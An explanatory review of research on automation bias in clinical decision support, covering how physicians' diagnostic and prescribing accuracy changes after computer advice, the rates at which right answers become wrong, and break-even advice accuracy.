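# Automation bias in clinical decision support: how computer advice changes physicians' decisions, and what that implies for human oversight

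## Clinical decision support and the idea of automation bias

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a list of diagnoses, an alert or a reading of an image. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. The bias matters here because a doctor, nurse or pharmacist makes the decision, and safety depends partly on that person noticing when the software's advice is wrong. In experiments, clinicians sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one suggested by a computer.

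Regulators also rely on the clinician. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees clinical software that counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions that a program must meet to fall outside that category. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it. This is a form of human oversight, meaning that a person can check, reject or correct a system's output before it takes effect. Automation bias is a reason to ask how well such oversight works.

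### What the software does

Clinical decision support programs go back to the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional design, in which the software matches a patient's characteristics to a stored body of clinical knowledge and presents the clinician with an assessment or a recommendation. This knowledge is often written as if-then rules, such as "if the doctor orders a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes, then show a warning." Other systems replace the rules with statistical patterns that a machine-learning program has extracted from data, and clinicians often cannot follow how these systems reach a recommendation.

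In a traditional diagnostic program, the doctor enters symptoms, signs and test results, and the program returns a list of possible diagnoses, often with the most likely first. The doctor still has to work out the diagnosis from that list. Quick Medical Reference and Iliad, which were used in the early experiments, are programs of this type. Sutton and colleagues say such programs had limited influence partly because doctors had to type in the patient's data by hand.

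An automatic reading of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, is much more definite advice. Software measures the repeated waves in the trace, looks for rhythm disturbances or signs of structural abnormality, and prints a conclusion, such as "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers), on the same sheet. The doctor has not asked for this reading, but the evidence for and against it is on the page, so a doctor who can read an ECG can check it immediately.

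Clinicians can also consult large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. A clinician describes the case in ordinary language, reads the reply, and can ask further questions. The reply may contain a confabulation, a false statement that looks true, and may sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

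The clinician's role is usually the same whatever form the advice takes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls the usual exchange transactional, meaning that the system produces an output and the clinician accepts, rejects or modifies it.

The way the advice arrives matters more. Clinicians consult a diagnostic program or a language model when they have a question, whereas an electronic prescribing system checks each order as the doctor enters it and may interrupt with an unrequested warning. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* divides such prompts into active ones, which the user has to act on, and passive ones, which appear on the screen without stopping the user. The printed ECG reading is closer to the passive kind.

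A doctor who consults a program has usually thought about the case already and has some doubt to settle, whereas an alert interrupts the doctor during another task. If too many alerts are trivial, users start to dismiss them regardless of importance, a problem known as alert fatigue. Doctors can also rely on alerts too much. When a system normally warns of trouble, a doctor can start to assume that no warning means no problem. A program that the doctor has to open does not give this false reassurance while it is closed.

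### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias came from aviation. By the 1990s, flight management computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes, navigating, and detecting and diagnosing faults, and airlines and safety agencies had promoted them as a cure for human error. Two psychologists, Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago, suspected that the computers also led to a new type of error. In an early simulator study, Mosier and colleagues tested whether pilots would follow an automated checklist when the cockpit instruments contradicted it. They simulated an engine fire and had the checklist advise pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning.

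Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, used the term automation bias for errors that people make when they rely on automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or rule of thumb, is roughly "if the computer indicates it, it is so", and it saves people the work of checking the other instruments. Some later writers credit the term to a 1999 paper by Skitka, but the 1996 paper already has it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the same wording in their 1998 study of airline cockpits, which became the standard reference. The 1996 paper also mentions medical diagnostics, along with nuclear power plants, as a field that was becoming more automated.

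In the earlier cockpit papers, automation bias means the errors themselves. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on healthcare, defines it as a tendency to over-rely on automation. A doctor who accepts every printed ECG reading without checking it always shows this tendency, but makes an error only when a reading is wrong. Counting errors therefore gives only a partial measure of the tendency, and a very accurate system can hide it almost completely.

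### Commission errors, omission errors and complacency

Mosier and Skitka divided the errors into two kinds, a division medical researchers still use. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, ECG software might print "atrial fibrillation" over the trace of a patient whose rhythm is normal, and the doctor might accept the reading and prescribe a blood thinner the patient does not need. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious disease, cites this kind of mistake as a documented case of automation bias.

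An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not point it out. In electronic prescribing, for example, a doctor might order a dangerous combination of drugs, and the software might fail to raise an alert. The doctor, used to being alerted to problems, then signs the order. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) examines both kinds of error in this setting.

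Neither error by itself proves that the person was biased. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the term applies only where evidence against the machine's output was available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if there is nothing to check it against. Similarly, a general practitioner who asks a program about a disease that neither can test for at the time may well be misled. The result is a commission error, but it is hard to say what evidence the practitioner neglected.

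Jovchevski and colleagues divide the cases that qualify as automation bias into a weak form, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which the person knows of it and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as misplaced deference. The distinction matters for remedies because making the evidence easier to find helps only a person who has not looked. The weak form lacks verification, meaning a check of the advice against independent information before acting on it. In the strong form, the person may have verified the advice and then discounted the result.

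Complacency is an older concept related to automation bias, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. In the stricter sense, complacency is poor monitoring of a system that its user believes to be reliable. A nurse with six patients who has stopped checking an infusion pump because it has never failed is complacent, even though the pump has recommended nothing. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* makes a similar distinction. It describes automation bias as clinicians accepting a system's guidance and no longer looking for confirming evidence, and complacency as people missing the mistakes of a generally reliable system, especially when they are handling several tasks and are near the end of a shift.

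Automation bias and complacency overlap in omission errors. A doctor who misses a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared has used the system as a substitute for checking, which is automation bias, and has also failed to monitor a system believed to be reliable, which is complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. On their account, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. Researchers had treated automation bias as a special case of faulty decision-making, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that it also depends on how people direct their attention.

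Their synthesis fits the weak form of automation bias better than the strong form. Inattention explains why a doctor did not look at the ECG trace, but it explains less well why a doctor who looked and saw a normal rhythm still deferred to the printout. This second commission error is the clearest case of automation bias without complacency, while the nurse's unwatched pump is the clearest case of complacency without automation bias.

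### How researchers test for it

Researchers study the effect of advice in three main ways, each suited to a different question. Much of the disagreement over automation bias comes from reading the results of one method as if they came from another.

The simplest study design compares the same clinician's answers before and after advice. The clinician reads a case and records an answer, then sees the computer's advice and answers again. Goddard (2012) explains in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis built on an experiment of this type with general practitioners, that psychologists use the same procedure, called the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from one another. The two answers to each case can be right both times, wrong both times, wrong then right, or right then wrong. Any change between them is called a decision switch. Because each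 clinician serves as their own comparison, the researcher can see which answers the advice corrected and which it made wrong.

This design is somewhat artificial because the clinician has to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. In ordinary work that often does not happen. For example, the computer's ECG reading is already on the sheet when the doctor picks it up. A person who has just written down a diagnosis may defend it more stubbornly than one who never formed a view, in which case the design understates reliance on the machine. The design is also poorly suited to studying omission errors, because the clinician has already searched the case unaided. A second look at a case may improve the answer even without advice.

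Comparing people who have advice with people who do not avoids these problems. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes such an experiment. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through eight trials containing 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions, while the others had only the instruments. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events, so both groups faced those six without help. Ordinary inattention would affect both groups alike, so any difference between them on these events had to come from the habit of having an aid.

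Comparing clinicians who receive advice with clinicians who don't shows the net effect of the advice, but not how many answers it corrected or spoiled. Suppose that clinicians without advice get 60 of 100 cases right and clinicians with advice get 70. The advice may have corrected ten answers and spoiled none, or corrected 25 and spoiled 15. Skitka pointed out a further difficulty with commission errors, in which people follow a bad recommendation. The group without an aid receives no recommendations, so it can't make these errors. Researchers can instead compare how often each group gets the same case wrong.

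In a planted-error study, researchers deliberately make some of the advice wrong, because real systems may err too rarely for a small experiment. If a program is wrong once in fifty cases, about two in three doctors who work through twenty cases will never see a mistake. Goddard therefore used a simulated system that gave wrong advice more often than a real one would. Researchers can plant errors whether they compare answers before and after advice, as Goddard did, or compare groups with and without an aid, as Skitka did. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe for nine clinical scenarios with correct, incorrect or no decision support, which allowed them to compare wrong advice directly with no advice.

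Skitka's planted errors also met the condition about contrary evidence. She told the students who had the aid that it was not completely reliable and that their other instruments were always accurate. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students could discover the conflict by checking the gauges, and they had a clear reason to trust the gauges over the aid. Clinical cases are rarely this clear, because the patient's history may be ambiguous and no one can promise the doctor that any one source is always right.

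Researchers can plant errors in the advice to isolate how wrong advice affects a decision, but they cannot use this method to measure how often clinicians go wrong in practice, because they chose how often the advice would be wrong. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those a working system makes. Participants may grow suspicious after a few bad recommendations, or trust the system more than they would at work if the experiment opens with a run of good ones. Estimating the harm on a hospital ward also requires the error rate of the system used there, which planted-error studies cannot supply.

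## How often physicians change a right answer to a wrong one

Two of the four outcomes in a before-and-after study change whether the answer is right. They are the positive consultation, where a wrong answer becomes right, and the negative consultation, where a right answer becomes wrong. The net gain is the number of positive consultations minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of cases, which equals the rise in accuracy.

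In the experiments that counted such changes, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one after computer advice (a negative consultation) in 5% to 11% of all cases. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one (a positive consultation) about twice as often, or more, wherever researchers reported enough to compare the two. The percentages understate how readily clinicians give up a right answer, because they are based on all cases, including the many in which the clinician's first answer was already wrong.

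### Two diagnostic programs and 36 hard cases

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999), ran from 1995 to 1998 at three American academic medical centres, none of which had helped to develop the software. Each centre recruited 24 internal medicine faculty members, 24 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 24 fourth-year medical students. The abstract calls all 216 participants physicians, although the 72 students had not yet qualified.

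The researchers prepared 36 difficult cases from real patients' records. Each participant trained on one of two diagnostic programs, Iliad or Quick Medical Reference (QMR), and then worked through nine of the cases. For each case, the participant wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses, consulted the program, and wrote a new list.

Iliad covered 920 diseases and attached an estimated probability to each suggestion. QMR covered 623 and rated the links between findings and diseases on five-point scales instead of using statistics. Users could also use Iliad to choose the next test, or QMR to compare two diseases. Participants decided what to type in, so two people with the same case could get different advice.

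The researchers lost one participant's data, which left 1,935 cases. Participants had the correct diagnosis on their list in 764 cases (39.5%) before using the program and in 879 (45.4%) afterwards. They added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases (12.0%, "positive consultations") and dropped it in 117 (6.0%, "negative consultations"), for a net gain of 115 cases, or 5.9%. In 939 cases (48.5%), the correct diagnosis was on neither list.

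An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on the doctor's list. The list could hold up to six diagnoses, according to *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a later trial that compares its own results with these. A negative consultation is one in which the doctor removed the correct diagnosis from the list, whether it had been ranked first or sixth. Moving it from first place to fifth did not count. The 6% is therefore not the rate at which these doctors would have gone on to treat a patient for the wrong disease.

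Friedman and colleagues also scored the quality of each list, and the mean score rose from 5.7 to 6.1, a modest gain of about a third of a standard deviation. QMR users improved more than Iliad users (0.45 of a standard deviation against 0.20). Students improved more than residents and faculty, but the difference between training levels only just reached statistical significance.

Including the students makes the programs look somewhat more useful to doctors than they were. *Early diagnostic suggestions* reports that the 144 internists' accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.8%, a gain of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 with the students included. By subtraction, the students must have gone from about a quarter of cases right to about a third.

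### The studies behind "6 to 11%"

In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003) gave two possible reasons why participants dropped correct diagnoses. The program might have misled them, or it might have given accurate information that they overlooked or misunderstood. Earlier researchers had looked closely at the physicians' answers but much less closely at what the program had displayed.

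Berner's group gave 70 internal medicine residents two to four hours of training on the diagnostic program QMR and two months of access to it. The residents then worked through four written cases, all rare or atypical. They listed their diagnoses, used QMR however they liked, and revised their lists, which could include up to 20 diagnoses. They also saved the last QMR screen they viewed, so the researchers had a record of what it displayed. Eight screens were missing, which left 272 cases. In 21 of these (8%), according to Goddard's thesis, the resident changed a right answer to a wrong one.

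The researchers called a diagnosis prominent if it was among the first ten on QMR's list. Whether the residents changed their diagnoses depended partly on whether the correct one was in that top ten. Goddard takes this as evidence that people are more likely to follow wrong advice when it is prominent. The study supports this only indirectly, because the researchers recorded where the correct diagnosis appeared and did not compare prominent wrong suggestions with less prominent ones.

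The same study also found that the residents mostly kept their initial diagnoses, and that those who already had the correct diagnosis in mind were more likely to get QMR to list it in the top ten, presumably because they entered the clinical findings that pointed to it. Both results complicate the idea that the program simply steers doctors. With this type of program, doctors on the right track tend to get better advice than those on the wrong one, which protects some right answers but gives less help to the doctors who most need correcting.

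An earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Effects of a Decision Support System on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance* (Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 1999), had 108 physicians use QMR on written cases. The researchers sorted the cases beforehand by difficulty and by how good QMR's information on each could be. This helps to separate the effect of a hard case from the effect of poor advice, whereas a plain count of negative consultations combines the two.

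The remaining studies tested clinicians who looked up information. Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (*Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?*, 2005) asked 26 hospital doctors, 18 family practitioners and 31 senior nurses to answer questions on eight clinical scenarios before and after using an online search system. The share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, the largest improvement in this group of studies, while clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases. In a 2006 study by McKibbon, physicians answered simulated clinical questions using electronic resources they chose themselves, and Goddard reports a negative consultation rate of 11%.

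The range of 6 to 11% comes from a review by Goddard and colleagues, which brought these four results together. It covers both search systems and diagnostic programs, which clinicians use differently. A search system finds documents, and the clinician has to work out what they imply for the patient. A clinician who ends up wrong may have found a poor source or misread a good one, without any machine having recommended the wrong answer. The upper end of the range comes from a study of a search system. The two studies of diagnostic programs give 6% and 8%.

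The range is also weak because, as Goddard points out in her thesis, none of the four studies reported how often the advice was right. Suppose that clinicians change six right answers to wrong ones in 100 cases. If the advice was wrong in ten of those cases, they followed most of the bad advice that could have changed a right answer to a wrong one, but if it was wrong in 60, they resisted nearly all of it. The researchers had also reported negative consultations only as a by-product of studies with other aims, and without a control condition, so Goddard left the four studies out of her pooled analysis. That analysis used a different group of experiments and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

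### A prescribing experiment with planted errors

Goddard's own experiment filled the gap by controlling the accuracy of the advice. Twenty-six general practitioners (GPs) in Britain's National Health Service each worked through 20 written scenarios online, for a total of 520 cases. The GPs were told they could assume the diagnosis in each scenario was correct, and had to decide what to prescribe. Because the experiment measured prescriptions rather than diagnoses, its error rate is not directly comparable with those from studies of the diagnostic programs.

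One scenario described a 23-year-old man with an infected bursa (a fluid-filled sac) at the elbow. The right prescription was the antibiotic flucloxacillin with a suitable painkiller. The prepared wrong answers were anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which would have left the infection untreated.

For each scenario, the GP typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 6. The simulated system then suggested a drug, dose and frequency, and the GP could keep the prescription or change it. Each GP received correct advice for 14 scenarios (70%) and wrong advice for six. The software chose at random which scenarios got the wrong advice. Goddard took the 70% accuracy rate from an aviation study, which suggested that people become more vigilant when a system is less reliable than that. An information page warned the GPs that some of the answers might be incorrect.

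Accuracy rose from 50.4% (262 cases) before the advice to 58.3% (303 cases) after it. The GPs corrected 68 wrong prescriptions and spoiled 27 right ones, for a net gain of about 8%. Set beside the diagnostic experiment, the pattern is similar:

| Before and after advice | Friedman and colleagues: diagnoses | Goddard: prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 647 (33.4%) | 235 (45.2%) |
| Wrong, then right | 232 (12.0%) | 68 (13.1%) |
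| Right, then wrong | 117 (6.0%) | 27 (5.2%) |
| Wrong, then wrong | 939 (48.5%) | 190 (36.5%) |
| All cases | 1,935 | 520 |

The GPs changed their prescriptions more often than the table suggests. They switched in 22.5% of cases, and about a fifth of these switches replaced one wrong prescription with another, or one right prescription with another. Most of the GPs (15 of 26) changed at least one right answer to a wrong one, and all but two changed at least one prescription. Those who switched most often also tended to lose the most right answers, partly because every lost answer is itself a switch.

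#### Trust, confidence and experience

Before the experiment, Goddard asked GPs how much they trusted decision support in general, and their answers had no detectable relation to switching. Afterwards, Goddard asked about this particular system, and the 18 GPs who said they trusted it had changed more prescriptions than the eight who distrusted it. This difference is hard to interpret, because GPs who had just taken much of the system's advice may have reported trusting it for that reason. Four GPs described the advice as unreliable, yet each had changed between two and four prescriptions, and two of them had changed right answers to wrong ones.

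The result was clearer for confidence before the advice, which averaged 3.76 out of 6 for prescriptions the GP went on to change and 4.5 for those the GP kept. Taking advice mainly when unsure is sensible, and it accounts for some of the benefit as well as some of the harm. More worryingly, the GPs were just as confident after changing a right prescription to a wrong one as after changing a wrong one to a right one, so a harmful change left them with no extra doubt to prompt a second check.

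The GPs had between two and 40 years of clinical experience. Those with more experience changed fewer prescriptions (a rank correlation of −0.61), but they were not detectably more accurate before the advice. If experienced GPs keep their answers more often without being right more often, they avoid following bad advice but also miss some good advice. Goddard found no significant difference in switching by age or by how often the GP used decision support at work. The GPs were initially less accurate and less confident on the scenarios classed as hard, but they did not change significantly more right answers to wrong ones on those than on the medium scenarios.

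Most of these comparisons cover switches of any kind. There were only 27 negative consultations, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. GPs who trusted the system and GPs with less experience changed more right answers to wrong ones, but the p-value was 0.07 in each comparison. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which consider only differences in the expected direction. Conventional two-sided tests would give about 0.14. The experiment therefore does not establish whether trust or inexperience makes a doctor more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one.

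Goddard also had great difficulty recruiting. A mailing company emailed 3,005 GPs, and only 23 clicked through to the study within a week. Others came through personal contacts. People who volunteer for a study of medical software may like such software more than their colleagues do, and may be more willing to take its advice.

The scoring also added switches in both directions. GPs wrote their prescriptions in their own words and sometimes left out the dose. If a GP then adopted a wrong dose from the advice, Goddard marked the first answer as right. If the GP adopted the right dose, she marked the first answer as wrong. She did this to capture the direction of the change, but as a result the second answer sometimes determined the score of the first. When two hospital doctors and a pharmacist scored a sample of 20 cases, the raters agreed 85% of the time.

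### Radiographers and an unreliable image model

Both experiments in the table used text. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested advice on X-ray images. The model giving the advice had performed well on laboratory test images but poorly on images from an Australian hospital, which suited the researchers because they wanted to study how people respond to a system that works badly. They chose 21 arm and hand examinations at random from the hospital set, and the model was right on 12 of them (57%).

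The 94 participants, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, each read three examinations. They judged whether each image showed an abnormality and then saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the areas that had most influenced the model. After viewing all the images in an examination, they saw the model's yes-or-no output and its percentage confidence, and judged again.

Average accuracy was 52.2% without help, 52.8% after the heatmap and 60.6% after the verdict. Accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6% when the model was right and fell from 62.3% to 57.5% when it was wrong. The fall was larger among students (59.0% to 49.4%) than among qualified radiographers (68.6% to 64.3%). Students also reported changing their minds more often after the verdict (32.7% of responses, against 19.3%), which is consistent with Goddard's finding about experience.

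These are net changes, not counts of negative consultations. Some participants may have moved from wrong to right while the model was wrong, so the fall of 4.8 points is a lower limit on the number of right answers lost. The rise when the model was right was statistically significant, but Rainey and colleagues list no significant change when it was wrong, so the estimate of harm is much less certain than the estimate of benefit.

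The overall gain is also less certain than it looks. The researchers scored the unaided answers image by image and the final answers examination by examination. By the time participants gave a final answer, they had seen every view of the bone and had looked through all the images a second time, just before the verdict appeared. Some of the improvement may be due to that second viewing.

The participants' unaided accuracy of 52% on a yes-or-no question was barely better than chance. Viewing conditions may partly explain the low figure, since 43% of participants looked at the images on a mobile phone instead of a diagnostic screen. With accuracy this low, many of the right answers they gave up were probably guesses, not considered judgements. Participants seem to have noticed that the model was poor. Their mean trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 over the course of the study,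 among both students and qualified radiographers.

### The same errors as a share of different totals

The losses look small partly because researchers divide them by all cases, including those in which participants had no correct diagnosis to lose. In the diagnostic experiment, the 117 lost diagnoses are 6% of all 1,935 cases, but 15% of the 764 cases in which participants initially had the correct diagnosis.

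In Goddard's study, physicians changed 27 prescriptions from right to wrong, which is 5.2% of all cases and 10% of the 262 prescriptions that were right at first. Because Goddard controlled the advice, she could also divide the 27 by the 156 times the system gave wrong advice. This gives 17%, assuming that wrong advice led to all 27 errors.

| Study | Right answers lost, as a share of all cases | As a share of answers that had been right | As a share of wrong advice given |
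|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 6% | 15% | Advice accuracy not stated |
| Westbrook and colleagues | 7% | About 25% | Advice accuracy not stated |
| Goddard | 5% | 10% | 17% |

Even the 17% understates how often wrong advice led GPs to abandon a right prescription, because some of that advice went to GPs whose prescription was already wrong. GPs were right about half the time before the advice, and the software assigned wrong advice at random, so roughly 79 of the 156 pieces of wrong advice would have gone to GPs who had prescribed correctly. On that estimate, those GPs switched to a wrong prescription about a third of the time.

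The same 27 errors can therefore be correctly reported as doctors being misled in 5% of all cases, or in about 34% of the cases where they were right at first and then received wrong advice. A hospital can use the first figure to estimate how many of its patients might be affected, provided that its cases and software resemble those in the experiment. But that figure is a poor measure of how well doctors resist bad advice, because it falls as the software improves, even if doctors get no better at resisting it. The second figure is the one needed to judge whether a clinician will catch an error.

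The distinction gets lost when people quote the research. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for people who work on hospital safety, gives 6 to 11% as how often clinicians override their own right decisions in favour of erroneous advice. The article also describes a nurse who took a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet. The nurse noticed that the cabinet's display did not match the patient's medication record but trusted the display. The patient received the heart drug diltiazem instead of the epilepsy drug Dilantin and developed dangerously low blood pressure and a slow pulse. The studies' percentages include all the cases in which the machine was right and all those in which the clinician had been wrong from the start, so they do not show how often a clinician in that nurse's position goes along with the machine, although a reader could easily take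 them that way.

The choice of total also affects how large the benefits appear. In the diagnostic experiment, positive consultations outnumbered negative ones by two to one, partly because the cases were hard and participants began with 1,171 wrong answers and only 764 right ones. They corrected 20% of their wrong answers and changed 15% of their right ones to wrong ones. In Goddard's experiment, the GPs started with about as many right answers as wrong ones. They corrected 26% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones.

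### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

Friedman and colleagues describe their experiment as a partially randomised controlled trial, but no group went through the cases twice without a program, so nobody can tell how many answers would have changed anyway.

Some physicians would have improved their answers just by looking at the case a second time. Friedman himself has described this effect, which makes the program look more helpful than it was. Goddard tried to prevent it by not letting the GPs reread the scenario once the advice had appeared. This made the test less realistic, because a GP at work can always go back to the notes, and rereading them is one way to catch bad advice.

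Other answers would have changed at random. Someone torn between two diagnoses may list one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. If overall accuracy stays the same, such changes turn about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. They inflate the positive and negative counts about equally, so they should have little effect on the net gain of 115 cases, though the second-look effect could still have influenced it. However, random changes may account for an unknown number of the 117 negative consultations, which would then have had nothing to do with the program.

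Even when the program contributed to the error, its advice may have been right. A doctor may misunderstand a correct suggestion, as Berner's group pointed out. A limit on the length of the list can also do harm, because a participant who adds two plausible suggestions from the program may have to drop two of their own, one of which may be right. Some doctors were simply unsure. Goddard accepts that a GP might abandon a right prescription out of uncertainty and not because a machine proposed another, and the lower confidence before switches fits that explanation. She argues that the same mixture of causes exists in ordinary practice. Her argument is a fair reason to count such errors among the system's harms, but a weaker reason to attribute them all to automation bias.

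Her experiment gives stronger evidence than the others that the advice caused part of the harm. The software randomly assigned wrong advice to scenarios, so a hard scenario or a hesitant GP can't explain a consistent difference between right and wrong advice. When she compared each GP's switches, she found that GPs were more likely to switch to a wrong prescription when the advice was wrong.

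## When advice does more good than harm

In the before-and-after experiments, clinicians changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong after seeing the computer's advice. The result can be different for a doctor who is usually right, because that doctor has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that bad advice could change. The same software can therefore make one doctor more accurate and another less accurate.

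### Net gain and break-even accuracy

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 60 of 100 cases right, and a program gives right advice in 80% of cases. Of the 40 cases the doctor gets wrong, 32 come with right advice. If the doctor accepts half of it, 16 wrong answers become right. Of the 60 cases the doctor gets right, 12 come with wrong advice. If the doctor accepts a quarter of it, three right answers become wrong. The net gain is 13 cases in 100.

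The same calculation works for any doctor and any program, given four quantities:

- h, the baseline accuracy: the share of cases the doctor gets right without advice
- q, the advice accuracy: the share of cases in which the advice is right
- g, the rate at which the doctor accepts right advice after starting with a wrong answer
- l, the rate at which the doctor accepts wrong advice after starting with a right answer

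Positive consultations make up (1 − h)qg of all cases and negative consultations make up h(1 − q)l, so:

Net gain = (1 − h)qg − h(1 − q)l

The advice accuracy at which the two terms cancel out is the break-even accuracy. Setting the net gain to zero and solving for q gives:

Break-even accuracy = hl / (hl + (1 − h)g)

For the doctor in the example, break-even accuracy is about 43%. The program could be much less accurate than the doctor and still do no net harm, because this doctor accepts right advice twice as readily as wrong advice. A doctor who accepts both equally readily has a break-even accuracy of h, and so gains only from advice more accurate than their own judgment.

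The formula assumes that every change of answer is a response to the advice, although some doctors would have changed their minds anyway. It also assumes that each answer and each piece of advice is either right or wrong, which suits a single recommendation better than a list of 20 possible diagnoses.

It also assumes that the advice is just as accurate on the cases the doctor gets wrong as on the others. This may not hold for real programs, because an unusual case can mislead both the doctor and the software. Berner's residents, for example, tended to get better advice when they already had the right diagnosis in mind. When errors overlap like this, doctors get good advice on fewer of the cases they had wrong, but also get bad advice on fewer of the cases they had right. If a doctor accepts right and wrong advice equally readily, these two effects cancel, and the net gain is the acceptance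 rate multiplied by (q − h), however much the errors overlap.

### Break-even accuracy in the prescribing experiment

Goddard fixed the accuracy of the advice at 70% and assigned the errors at random, so her counts are enough to estimate all four quantities. She did not calculate a break-even accuracy, so the figures below are new calculations from her data.

The GPs started with 258 wrong prescriptions. They would have received right advice on about 181 of these, and they corrected 68, so g is about 0.38. They would have received wrong advice on roughly 79 right prescriptions, and they gave up 27, so l is about 0.34. Both rates assume that wrong advice was equally common for right and wrong first prescriptions.

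With these values, break-even accuracy is about 48%. The actual advice was well above that, which is why the GPs gained. More accurate doctors who accepted advice at the same rates would need much better software:

| Doctor's accuracy without advice | Break-even accuracy of the advice | Net effect of advice that is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Goddard's GPs) | 48% | +7.9 points |
| 65% | 63% | +2.5 points |
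| 80% | 78.5% | −3.0 points |
| 90% | 89% | −6.6 points |

The lower rows are illustrations rather than predictions, because g and l would change with skill. A doctor who is right 90% of the time probably has better reasons to reject a bad suggestion, which would lower l and the break-even accuracy. The same doctor may also dismiss good suggestions more readily, which would lower g and raise the break-even accuracy. Either effect could explain why Goddard's more experienced GPs changed fewer prescriptions. For a given level of skill, the break-even accuracy depends on the ratio of l to g. A doctor with 80% accuracy who accepted right advice twice as readily as wrong advice would break even when the advice was right 67% of the time.

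#### Could the GPs tell good advice from bad?

The GPs in Goddard's study accepted right advice only slightly more readily than wrong advice. They made 95 switches that changed whether the prescription was right, and 27 of these (28.4%) went from right to wrong. Since 30% of the advice was wrong, GPs who accepted advice regardless of its quality should have gone from right to wrong in about 30% of such switches. The difference between 28.4% and 30% was not statistically significant.

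The 30% benchmark applies here only because the GPs began with about as many right answers as wrong ones. Doctors who began with 80% right answers would have had more of them to lose, so if they had taken the same advice indiscriminately, about 63% of these switches would have been from right to wrong.

The GPs' prescriptions improved mainly because the software was right more often than they were (70% against 50%). Their ability to pick out its better suggestions contributed very little. The share of correct prescriptions rose by 7.9 percentage points with the software's advice, and replacing a random 37% of the GPs' prescriptions with the software's would have raised it by about 7.2.

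GPs may still have some ability to judge advice, because 95 switches are too few to rule it out. The 95% confidence interval around the 28.4% runs from about 20% to 38%, which is consistent with GPs accepting right advice one and a half times as readily as wrong advice. The software also gave no reasons for its suggestions. When Goddard asked the GPs afterwards what mattered in the design of such systems, they most often mentioned a rationale for the advice.

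### When one kind of error is worse than another

Net gain counts every lost answer and every corrected answer equally, but their consequences for patients may be very different. Suppose a radiologist plans to recall ten women for further tests, five healthy and five with cancer, but decides against it on the software's advice. The net gain is zero. But the healthy women avoid a second appointment, perhaps a biopsy, and some anxious weeks, while the women with cancer may go untreated until the next screening round or until they notice a lump.

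Goddard's scoring has the same limitation. She notes that prescriptions can range from ideal to "fatally dangerous", but she had to mark each as correct or incorrect. A GP who corrected two slightly wrong doses and then switched a third patient from the correct drug to a dangerous one would have a net gain of one correct prescription.

One remedy is to weight each outcome by its consequences. The GPs corrected about 2.5 prescriptions for every one they spoiled, so the advice did more good than harm as long as the average spoiled prescription was less than 2.5 times as harmful as the average error it corrected. If a spoiled prescription were five times as harmful, the break-even accuracy for these GPs would rise from 48% to about 82%, and advice that was 70% accurate would have harmed patients overall.

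The weights depend partly on values, and people can reasonably disagree about how many needless biopsies are worth one earlier cancer diagnosis. Researchers can avoid choosing a number by reporting the two kinds of error separately. In screening, they usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

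### Doctors with AI against AI alone

A positive net gain means that the doctor does better with the advice than without it, but not necessarily better than the advice alone. Goddard's GPs got 58% of their prescriptions right after seeing the advice, but would have got 70% right by copying every suggestion.

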